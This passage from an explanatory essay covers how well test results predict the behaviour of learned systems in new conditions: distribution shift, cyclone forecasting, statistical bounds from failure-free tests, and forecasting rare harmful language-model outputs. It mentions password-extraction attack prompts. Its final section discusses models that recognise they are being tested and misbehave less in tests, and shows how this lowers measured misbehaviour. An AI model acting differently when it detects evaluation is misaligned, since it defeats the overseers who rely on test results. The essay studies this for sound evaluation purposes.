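R² measures the fit across all the models, from very weak to very strong. If the new scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across models, the typical error would be about 2.5 points with an R² of 0.984 and about 14 points with an R² of 0.536. An error of 2.5 points is small enough to separate a model at 60% from one at 80%, but too large to choose between two models a point apart.

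### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals, a model decides whether a small patch contains a tumour. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate on images from a new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some models handled those differences much better than others. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation, but altering the training images more aggressively reduced it. The pattern was also irregular for CIFAR-10 images with certain kinds of added noise.

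The line can even slope downwards. In the earlier skin-lesion example, a network that relied only on doctors' ink marks was right 90% of the time at the first hospital. Suppose that another network, judging only the lesion, is right 80% of the time at every hospital. A third uses the ink for a randomly chosen share q of the lesions and judges the rest by their appearance. Its accuracy at the first hospital is

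80 + 10q

per cent. At the second hospital, which has no ink marks, the ink rule is right only about the harmless lesions. If these make up half of the total, the third network's accuracy there is

80 − 30q

per cent. Every point that reliance on ink adds at the first hospital costs three points at the second. The relation is a perfect straight line, and anyone who picks the highest-scoring network at the first hospital will pick the worst one for the second.

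Now suppose a researcher tests the networks at a third hospital, where doctors also mark lesions and the ink is right 85% of the time. Accuracy there is 80 + 5q per cent, so it rises with accuracy at the first hospital. Progress on the original test carries over to this hospital only because the shortcut still works. An upward line is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the new conditions remove the shortcuts developers are worried about.

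### Test queries unlike those in training

Developers who have only one data set can still choose test cases that differ from the training data. Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this for search engines in *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models*. A retrieval model ranks passages of text by how well they answer a query. Zhan and colleagues count a test query as interpolation if it is similar to at least one training query, and as extrapolation otherwise.

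Standard tests contained mostly queries that resembled training queries. On one popular test set, people judged that 51% of the queries had the same intent as a training query and another 28% had a similar intent. For example, the test set included a query about what it means "if your tsh is low" (TSH is a thyroid hormone), and the training set included the same question about "my tsh".

To test interpolation and extrapolation separately, Zhan and colleagues kept the test queries fixed and changed the training data. They trained 24 models on queries similar to the test queries and another 24 on a set that left out the most similar queries. They then tried all 48 models on 14 new collections and calculated the rank correlation between the original and new scores. This is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

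| New collection | Correlation with scores on similar queries | Correlation with scores on dissimilar queries |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from Wikipedia (NQ) | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Questions from Stack Exchange forums | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| COVID-19 research | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Counterarguments | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Financial questions | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Evidence about climate claims | −0.52 | −0.35 |

In nine of the 14 collections, the scores on dissimilar queries were clearly the better predictor, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.94, compared with 0.54 to 0.79. The two columns come from different sets of models, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the difference is large and fairly consistent.

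Dissimilar queries did not help everywhere. Models that did better on the original test tended to do worse at finding evidence about climate claims, whichever kind of query the researchers used. Zhan and colleagues suspect this is because relevance is defined differently. A search engine should find passages that answer a question, but in the climate collection the relevant passages are those that provide evidence about a claim. Testing with less familiar queries doesn't account for this change in what counts as a correct answer.

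The choice of test could also change which model looked better. Dense retrieval turns each query and each passage into a single list of numbers and compares the lists, while ColBERT compares individual words. With 14,000 training queries, dense retrieval scored 0.617 and ColBERT 0.597 on queries similar to the training queries, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top ten results. On dissimilar queries, dense retrieval fell to 0.529 and ColBERT only to 0.585.

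### A weather model without strong storms

Dissimilar queries may still resemble the training data in ways nobody measured. Researchers can run a cleaner experiment with weather models by removing every storm above a certain strength from the training data and then testing the model on storms above that strength.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. Normal pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and Category 5 storms, the strongest, fall below about 970 hPa in their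 data.

They took weather data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they made another training set by removing a quarter of the data at random while keeping the strong storms. A third set left out strong storms only in the western Pacific, and a fourth left them out only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each set and five on the full data, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

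The networks whose training data included strong storms predicted the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it somewhat. Those trained without strong storms from anywhere in the world failed to predict it. Hurricane Lee's winds, for example, rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Almost all forecasts from the networks trained on the full data or on the randomly reduced data reached Category 5. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hPa in five days. When started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. This resembles the drift towards familiar outputs that Kang and colleagues saw in other networks.

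Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. A storm's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not unusual even when the storm itself is unusual.

The networks' training data also included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, so by the range of pressures alone, predicting many of the test storms would have counted as interpolation. But storms outside the tropics get their energy from a different process and have a different pattern of winds, and they didn't help the networks predict tropical cyclones.

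Training on strong storms from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong storms in the western Pacific predicted that all the Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for many storms the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. The same was true of the North Atlantic. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, the networks did about as well as those trained on the full data set. Tropical cyclones work in much the same way in both oceans, so a storm stronger than any in the training data for one ocean can still resemble storms in the training data for the other. The experiment tested one kind of network on one kind of event, although Sun and colleagues expect similar models to behave alike.

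### Forecasting broken records

Record-breaking weather also tests extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with the main physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF on records for heat, cold and wind. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the AI models predicted too few broken records and underestimated how extreme the weather would be, especially when a record was broken by a large margin. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that AI weather models are structurally limited in their ability to extrapolate.

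Van Velthoven and colleagues argue that the comparison can't establish this. The AI models gave a single forecast, and models trained to minimise squared error learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C, and the record is 41. The best forecast by squared error is the average, 40. When the record is broken, the high is 42 or 44, so this forecast is 3 degrees too low on average, and when the high is 44, it is 4 degrees too low. The error grows as the high exceeds the record by more, even though 40 was the best possible forecast of the average.

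A fairer test asks for probabilities and counts the days without records as well. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a score that, for heat, equals

∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz, over all values z above the record

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, x is the temperature that occurred, and 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and the high will be 42 with a probability of 20% and 38 otherwise. A forecaster who gives these probabilities scores 0.08 on a cool day and 1.28 on a hot one, or 0.32 on average. One who ignores the chance of a record averages 0.4, and one who puts it at 50% averages 0.5. The honest forecast wins, so the score doesn't reward exaggeration.

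Researchers compared four AI systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Like the ensemble, each AI system produces many possible forecasts. Two days ahead, the AI systems' scores were 18–34% better for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, their advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind records two days ahead, three of the systems scored 16–19% better than the ensemble, and the fourth, a small one, scored 29% worse.

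The AI systems' advantage grew for more extreme heat. At thresholds two standard deviations above the record, their forecasts two days ahead were 55% to 62% better. The standard deviation here measures how much each month's hottest reading varies from year to year. But only 28 readings were that hot, and nearby readings may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI systems gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 readings themselves, three of the four AI systems did worse than the ensemble. The evidence is better for extreme cold, because all four also had lower errors on the readings that passed the threshold.

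The answer also depends on the measurements. Van Velthoven and colleagues mostly used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also supplied most of the AI systems' training data. When they instead used the starting conditions of ECMWF's forecasts, three of the four AI systems generally lost their advantage at the heat record, though it mostly returned at hotter thresholds. The result was clearer in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), where probabilistic AI models beat the ECMWF ensemble on record heat in all regions and at all lead times considered, and weather station readings confirmed this.

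Even for models that give a single forecast, the ranking depends on the scoring rule. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics-based models usually do better when the score counts only extremes that happened, and that AI models usually do better when it penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts, then finds that two of the three AI models Zhang and colleagues had tested are the most informative about extremes in most settings.

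These results count against the strongest version of Zhang and colleagues' claim, but they don't contradict Sun and colleagues' experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a heat record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for the whole world, and their networks did much better when the data still included such storms in another ocean.

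Cyclone forecasts have also improved, more in position than in strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, the best model gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than ECMWF's ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate peak winds. It had learned mostly from ERA5, in which peak winds are also too weak, so some of this error may come from the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. Its developers report that it predicts intensity better than specialised physics-based models.

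Good average results on storm paths can also hide poor results on rare storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that, between 2020 and 2024, the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted storm paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few storms that turned suddenly.

### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

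Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, disputes the common view that learned systems are brittle, meaning that they work well within some range and break as soon as they leave it. He argues that the systems are far less reliable inside their range than safety engineers require. A classifier that handled ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to meet even the least demanding aviation standard he cites, which allows one failure in 1,000 hours. He also argues that performance usually falls off gradually outside that range.

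Lohn took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and degraded them in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening or covering parts of the image, with ten levels of severity for each. He ran five networks on the degraded images without retraining them. As the blur increased, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above the level of guessing. Accuracy dropped more suddenly with some of the other changes, and the networks differed in which changes they tolerated.

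Lohn also cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, and for people who transcribed the same recordings.

| Recordings | Words the system got wrong | Words people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly read books | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Speakers with Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% |
| Simulated background noise | 42.6% | 31.3% |

The system got worse under harder conditions, but so did people. This is good evidence that performance doesn't always drop sharply outside the training data, though Lohn notes that the training data may have included similar accents and noise.

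A smooth decline in average accuracy can also be made up of sudden failures on individual images. Suppose a network classifies each of 1,000 photographs correctly up to some level of blur and wrongly beyond it, and that this level varies evenly from 0 to 10 across the photographs. The network's accuracy then falls in a straight line from 100% to 0%, although its answer to each photograph changes abruptly. Someone who relies on the network for one kind of image would see its accuracy drop suddenly.

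The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. In one of Lohn's tests, a square covers part of the photograph, and its sides grow in equal steps to 150 pixels. Accuracy falls slowly at first and then faster, partly because each step adds more covered area than the one before. Halfway along the scale, the square covers only a quarter of its final area. The decline would look more even if accuracy were plotted against the area covered.

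Many changes have no natural scale. For example, a tissue image comes from either a familiar hospital or a new one. Some models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals did no better than chance at the new one. Zhao and colleagues' small language models scored perfectly on familiar pairs of operations but almost zero on certain new pairs. Lohn's curves come from gradually removing information from images, and they are little help in predicting performance when the task or the source of the data changes.

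In the cyclone experiment, the networks' predicted pressure levelled off at around 980 hPa as the real storms passed the strongest ones in the training data. A forecast of 980 hPa is wrong by 10 if the storm reaches 970, and by 50 if it reaches 930. The error grows gradually with the strength of the storm, but the networks predict a moderate storm when a devastating one is coming, with no sign that the forecast is wrong.

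## What can a run of tests without failure say about rare failures?

The cyclone networks failed on storms unlike any in their training data. A system can also fail in thoroughly tested conditions, because people use it far more often than anyone tested it. Suppose the delivery drone crashes once in 100,000 landings. The company will probably see no crash in 10,000 test landings, but if its customers make a million landings a day, there will be about ten crashes a day. A claim about those customers' landings extrapolates in quantity, even if every landing happens in the tested conditions.

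### The rule of three

Suppose the company draws 10,000 test landings at random from the conditions its customers fly in, and none ends in a crash. The measured crash rate is 0, but the true rate may not be. If each landing crashes with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n landings without a crash is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest crash rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this probability equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

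n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n tests without failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the rate were higher, fewer than 5% of runs of n tests would have no failures.

After 10,000 landings without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 0.03%. At a million landings a day, that allows about 300 crashes daily. The true number may be much lower, but these tests can't show that. Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare failures, would give a bound of 14,000 crashes a day.

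For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, since ln 0.01 is about −4.6. The company would need 3 million landings without a crash to bring the 95% bound down to one crash a day. One crash among the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 15,800 landings to get back to 0.03%. If the developers change the controller in response to the crash, they have a new system and must start the count again.

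### Even odds for another run of the same length

The company could instead ask how likely it is to repeat its perfect record. This takes a prior, a statement of how plausible each crash rate was before the tests. A simple choice is to treat all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n safe landings, Bayes' rule weights each rate p in proportion to (1 − p)^n. Averaging over these weights, the probability of m more safe landings is

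(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. After 10,000 safe landings, the probability is 99.99% that the next landing will be safe, 50% that the next 10,000 will all be safe, and 1% that a full day of a million landings will pass without a crash.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the even odds as the best prediction "in the absence of other information". The figure depends on the prior chosen to represent that absence. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1 and gives about 71% instead of 50%. Under either prior, the evidence supports a prediction about a period roughly as long as the tests, and that support weakens quickly for longer periods.

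### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries need far lower failure rates than the drone company could show. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, a catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of that type. A modern type makes 100 million to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so its critical systems may fail at most about once in a billion hours.

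In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) applies the rule of three to software that runs continuously, counting hours instead of landings. The table gives the results of his formula in years of testing.

| Failure rate to show with 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running nonstop | 1,000 copies running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
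| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

It would take a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 115,000 years, to give even odds that a system will run for another billion hours without failing. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing alone can't establish failure rates this low, and Littlewood and Strigini argued the same that year.

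Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time a test takes, but it can miss failures that build up slowly. Suppose a program has a counter that overflows after 500 hours without a restart. If 1,000 copies each run for 300 hours, they'll complete 300,000 hours without a failure, but any copy that later runs for three weeks (504 hours) without a restart will fail.

### What the calculation assumes

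The arithmetic is simple, but its assumptions are hard to meet. The tests must be independent and must follow the operational profile, which is how often different inputs occur in real use. A person or program must recognise every failure, and the system must stay the same throughout testing and use.

Ladkin shows how a tiny error in the profile can invalidate the result. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the developer's records of past use will usually contain no examples of that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail each time, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the records. If the combination occurs once in 10,000 uses, the failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, even if the records contain millions of successes.

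The relevant conditions may also include something nobody thought to record. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer had deliberately avoided making a program depend on GPS signals, and assured assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

If testers miss some failures, they have to divide the upper bound on the failure rate by the share of failures they notice. If they notice only a fifth, n apparent successes give a bound of about 15/n instead of 3/n. This matters for language models because testers often use another model to judge the answers. Few testers know what share of failures their judge misses, and without that number they can't correct the bound.

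The calculation also requires the chance of failure to be independent of what happened before. Ladkin considers a company that has records of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than three times what it needs to show a failure rate of 1 in 10 million hours. But an operating system carries information from one moment to the next, so its chance of failure can rise as it runs. Treating each run from start-up to shut-down as one test would avoid this problem. Ladkin objects that the exact sequence of inputs in such a run almost never occurs twice, so future use can't match the records. That is stricter than the mathematics, which only requires future runs to come from the same distribution as past ones. Still, his objection holds in practice, because it is very difficult to show that two distributions of such long sequences are the same.

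Software that returns to a fixed starting state after each use fits the calculation much better. Ladkin gives the example of a nuclear power plant's protection system, which reacts to a short series of measurements and then resets. A chatbot is similar if it starts every conversation afresh, but is more like the operating system if it keeps notes on earlier ones.

### Prior confidence that a system has no faults

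Aircraft manufacturers get their software certified without 115,000 years of testing because they have other information. Engineers examine how the software works, identify what could go wrong and check that the design prevents it, which can give them confidence that the software contains no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that confidence with the test results while assuming the worst about everything the engineers don't know.

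Suppose engineers are confident to degree θ that a system has no faults and will therefore never fail. Otherwise it has some unknown failure rate. Let x be the chance that the faulty system passes n tests. Its chance of passing those tests and then surviving another k × n uses is x^(k+1). Once the system has passed the n tests, the probability that it also survives the further uses is

(θ + (1 − θ)·x^(k+1)) / (θ + (1 − θ)·x)

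The engineers don't know x, so they take the value that makes this probability lowest. With θ = 95% and k = 10, that value is about 0.78, which corresponds to a system that fails about once in 4n uses. Such a system would probably pass the n tests and then fail in the next 10n uses. Even with this value, the probability of no failure in those 10n uses is 96.4%. Dividing the remaining 5% of belief among several failure rates can't make it lower.

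| Confidence that the system has no faults | Lowest probability of n more uses without failure | Lowest probability of 10n more uses without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 15.7% |

Without any such confidence, and with all failure rates equally plausible, the probability of 10n more failure-free uses was only about 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby use the 95% case to conclude that n hours without failure make another 10n likely.

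Bloomfield and Rushby then use this factor of ten repeatedly. The whole fleet may need a billion safe hours over its lifetime, but the few aircraft flying in the first year might need only 100,000, for which 10,000 hours of testing are enough, given 95% prior confidence. If the first year goes well, its 100,000 hours support a claim about the next million. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that early passengers face a greater risk than later ones, but argue that the risk is acceptable at every stage. They also report that Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, rejects this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when engineers have good reasons for their initial confidence.

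Koopman's condition is essential because most of the final confidence comes from the prior. Engineers who are 95% sure before testing that a system has no faults already believe it has at least a 95% chance of never failing. In the worst case, the tests raise their confidence that it will get through the next 10n uses without failing only from 95% to 96.4%.

Developers of learned systems would find such a prior very hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible at present, because developers arrive at a learned system's behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples and can't follow its internal workings in detail. For many learned systems the prior is false. An image classifier that gets 3% of its test images wrong, for example, certainly has faults, so θ is 0. To claim only that the system has no dangerous faults, developers would need a reason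 to think that its known errors could never be dangerous, and adversarial examples make that hard to argue. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather place simpler, better-understood systems around the learned one and claim the high confidence for those.

### How many miles would show that a self-driving car is safe?

Cars are a good test of these methods because people already accept a known level of risk from human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. Using 10 as a round number, the rule of three requires

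3 / (10 per billion miles) = 300 million miles

without a fatal accident before a company can say with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would need more than 11 years. Kalra and Paddock made this kind of calculation in 2016. To show that the cars are ten times safer than people, the same fleet would need 3 billion miles, or 114 years.

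A good car would also often fail this test. If it had half the human rate of fatal accidents, its chance of driving 300 million miles without one would be only 22%. A test that permits some accidents is fairer but takes longer. In 2 billion miles, human drivers would have about 20 fatal accidents. A company could claim with at least 95% confidence that its cars were safer if they had 12 or fewer. Cars with half the human rate would pass this test 79% of the time.

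Less severe crashes are more frequent, so the same mileage provides much more evidence about them. The table shows what we could learn from 100 million miles driven by a fleet whose true crash rate is half the human rate. The rate for fatal crashes is close to the actual rate, and the other two are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers in 100 million miles | Chance that the fleet can show it is better |
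|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1 | 100 | over 99% |
| Serious injury | 0.1 | 10 | 44% |
| Death | 0.01 | 1 | 0% |

At these rates, 100 million miles would settle the question for injuries in general. For serious injuries, it would be enough only if the fleet were much better than human drivers or lucky. It could not settle the question for deaths, because human drivers would have a 37% chance of causing none over that distance. A fleet with far fewer injuries would plausibly have fewer deaths too, since many of the same mistakes cause both, unless it has some rare and unusually deadly kind of crash of its own.

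The public may demand that driverless cars be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and in his view 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby think the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Showing a 100-fold improvement would take 30 billion miles without a death, and the developers would have to leave the software unchanged throughout or show that their updates hadn't made it worse.

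### Forecasting a language model's rare outputs

As with the beam, a record of passes doesn't show how close the system came to failing. Testers can often measure this for language models, because a model assigns a probability to every possible answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Many of the requests it refused in the first test therefore had a small chance of producing a harmful answer.

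Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. They call the chance that a query leads to a particular behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then in the upper tail

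log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores among their evaluation queries. To forecast the highest score among N queries in use, they extend the line to the score that one query in N exceeds. Setting S(ψ) equal to 1/N gives

ψ(N) = −(log N + b) / a

In terms of probabilities, this means −log p falls as a power of N. Suppose the evaluation has 1,000 queries, and the fitted line gives a probability of one in a million for the riskiest query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent of 10 has gone from −6 to −4, and its size is forecast to shrink by the same factor of 1.5 with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

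| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

The risk may also be spread over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%, though no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues use the same fitted line to forecast this total risk.

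### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance they generated 100,000 requests, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time.

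Across all the settings, 72% of the new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If both figures for the new method cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they give developers false reassurance.

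To save compute, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, although a model could reveal the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would produce the term with a probability above one half. However, none of the forecasts covered more than a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, and a popular chatbot answers billions.

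Other researchers try to measure rare outputs directly instead of extrapolating. One approach divides a rare event into more common steps. Suppose one partial answer in 100 reaches a first warning level, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those ends in failure. The failure rate is then one in a million, but a tester can estimate each step from a few thousand samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) similarly concentrates sampling on partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure, and reports more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling. Another direct method searches for inputs that trigger a rare output, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the search often finds none for the rarest outputs, and the method then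 estimates their probability as zero.

The shape of the tail is also easy to misread. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes three sources of false findings: small samples, scores with a fixed maximum, and choosing where the tail begins after seeing the results. In a test of toxic outputs with checks against all three, the shape of the tail did not distinguish four language models any better than their average scores and a measure of the size of their worst scores did.

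### When the mix of queries changes

Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation queries and the queries in use come from the same distribution, and they leave changes in that distribution to later work. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast also requires the line to stay straight far beyond the evaluation scores, and the evaluation to include the kinds of query that will turn out to be riskiest. By the rule of three, 1,000 random queries can easily miss any kind that makes up less than 0.3% of the total. A kind that makes up 0.01% has a 90% chance of being absent from the evaluation, yet it will appear about 100 times in a million queries.

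Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although both groups came from the same source and the mix of prompts hadn't changed. Jones and colleagues had generated all their requests about a substance from the same instructions, which probably made those requests more alike than real users' prompts and easier to forecast.

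The forecast was less accurate when the mix of prompts changed after the evaluation. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it with different tricks. When the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest family of tricks and the later prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also proved that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest risks, if the number of queries is large enough. Checking that new queries resemble the old ones on average is therefore not enough, because the forecast depends on the highest risks.

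Rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the tested models' safeguards. The estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for one request and 1.5 in 1,000 for one of its rewordings. They could still use 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. But they divided the reworded requests at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The result therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests more than about new kinds of request.

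Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned models so that the highest risks in a large set of prompts would lie close to the line fitted to a small set. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In the password experiment, the training worked about as well when the evaluation contained only the mildest tricks, but it required training on samples of the harsher ones. Developers would therefore need to know roughly how the mix would change before they could prepare the model for it.

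## Can tests of a model support claims about its deployment or its successors?

The forecasts of rare outputs became less accurate when the mix of prompts changed, even though the model stayed the same. Developers and regulators often apply test results across larger changes than that. They test a model in an artificial setting and draw conclusions about real use, test one version and release another, or measure this year's models to predict next year's.

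### A model that can tell it is being tested

Suppose the drone's controller could distinguish a wind tunnel from open air and landed more carefully in the tunnel. Tests at every wind speed would underestimate the crash rate, because they would all share a condition that real flights lack. Language models can detect such conditions from their input, because test scenarios often contain invented companies, unusually tidy files or a conspicuous temptation for the model.

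Researchers can measure this ability, known as evaluation awareness, by asking the model whether a transcript comes from a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case, which is 0.5 for guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83 and people reached 0.92. But a model that can identify tests when asked may not do so during ordinary work, so researchers also count unprompted remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. That count can be too low, since a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

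Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. To see what this could do to a test result, suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests, misbehaves at rate r in those and at rate u in the rest. The testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of

a·r + (1 − a)·u

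Suppose the model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and behaves in real use as it does in the other tests. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 79% of the true rate, and if it recognises 90%, the measured rate is a tenth of the true rate. A rise to 20.6% would therefore have a limited effect if the model remarked on every test it recognised. The rise would matter much more if the model remarked on only a small share of those tests, or if it mainly recognised the tests for the most serious behaviour.

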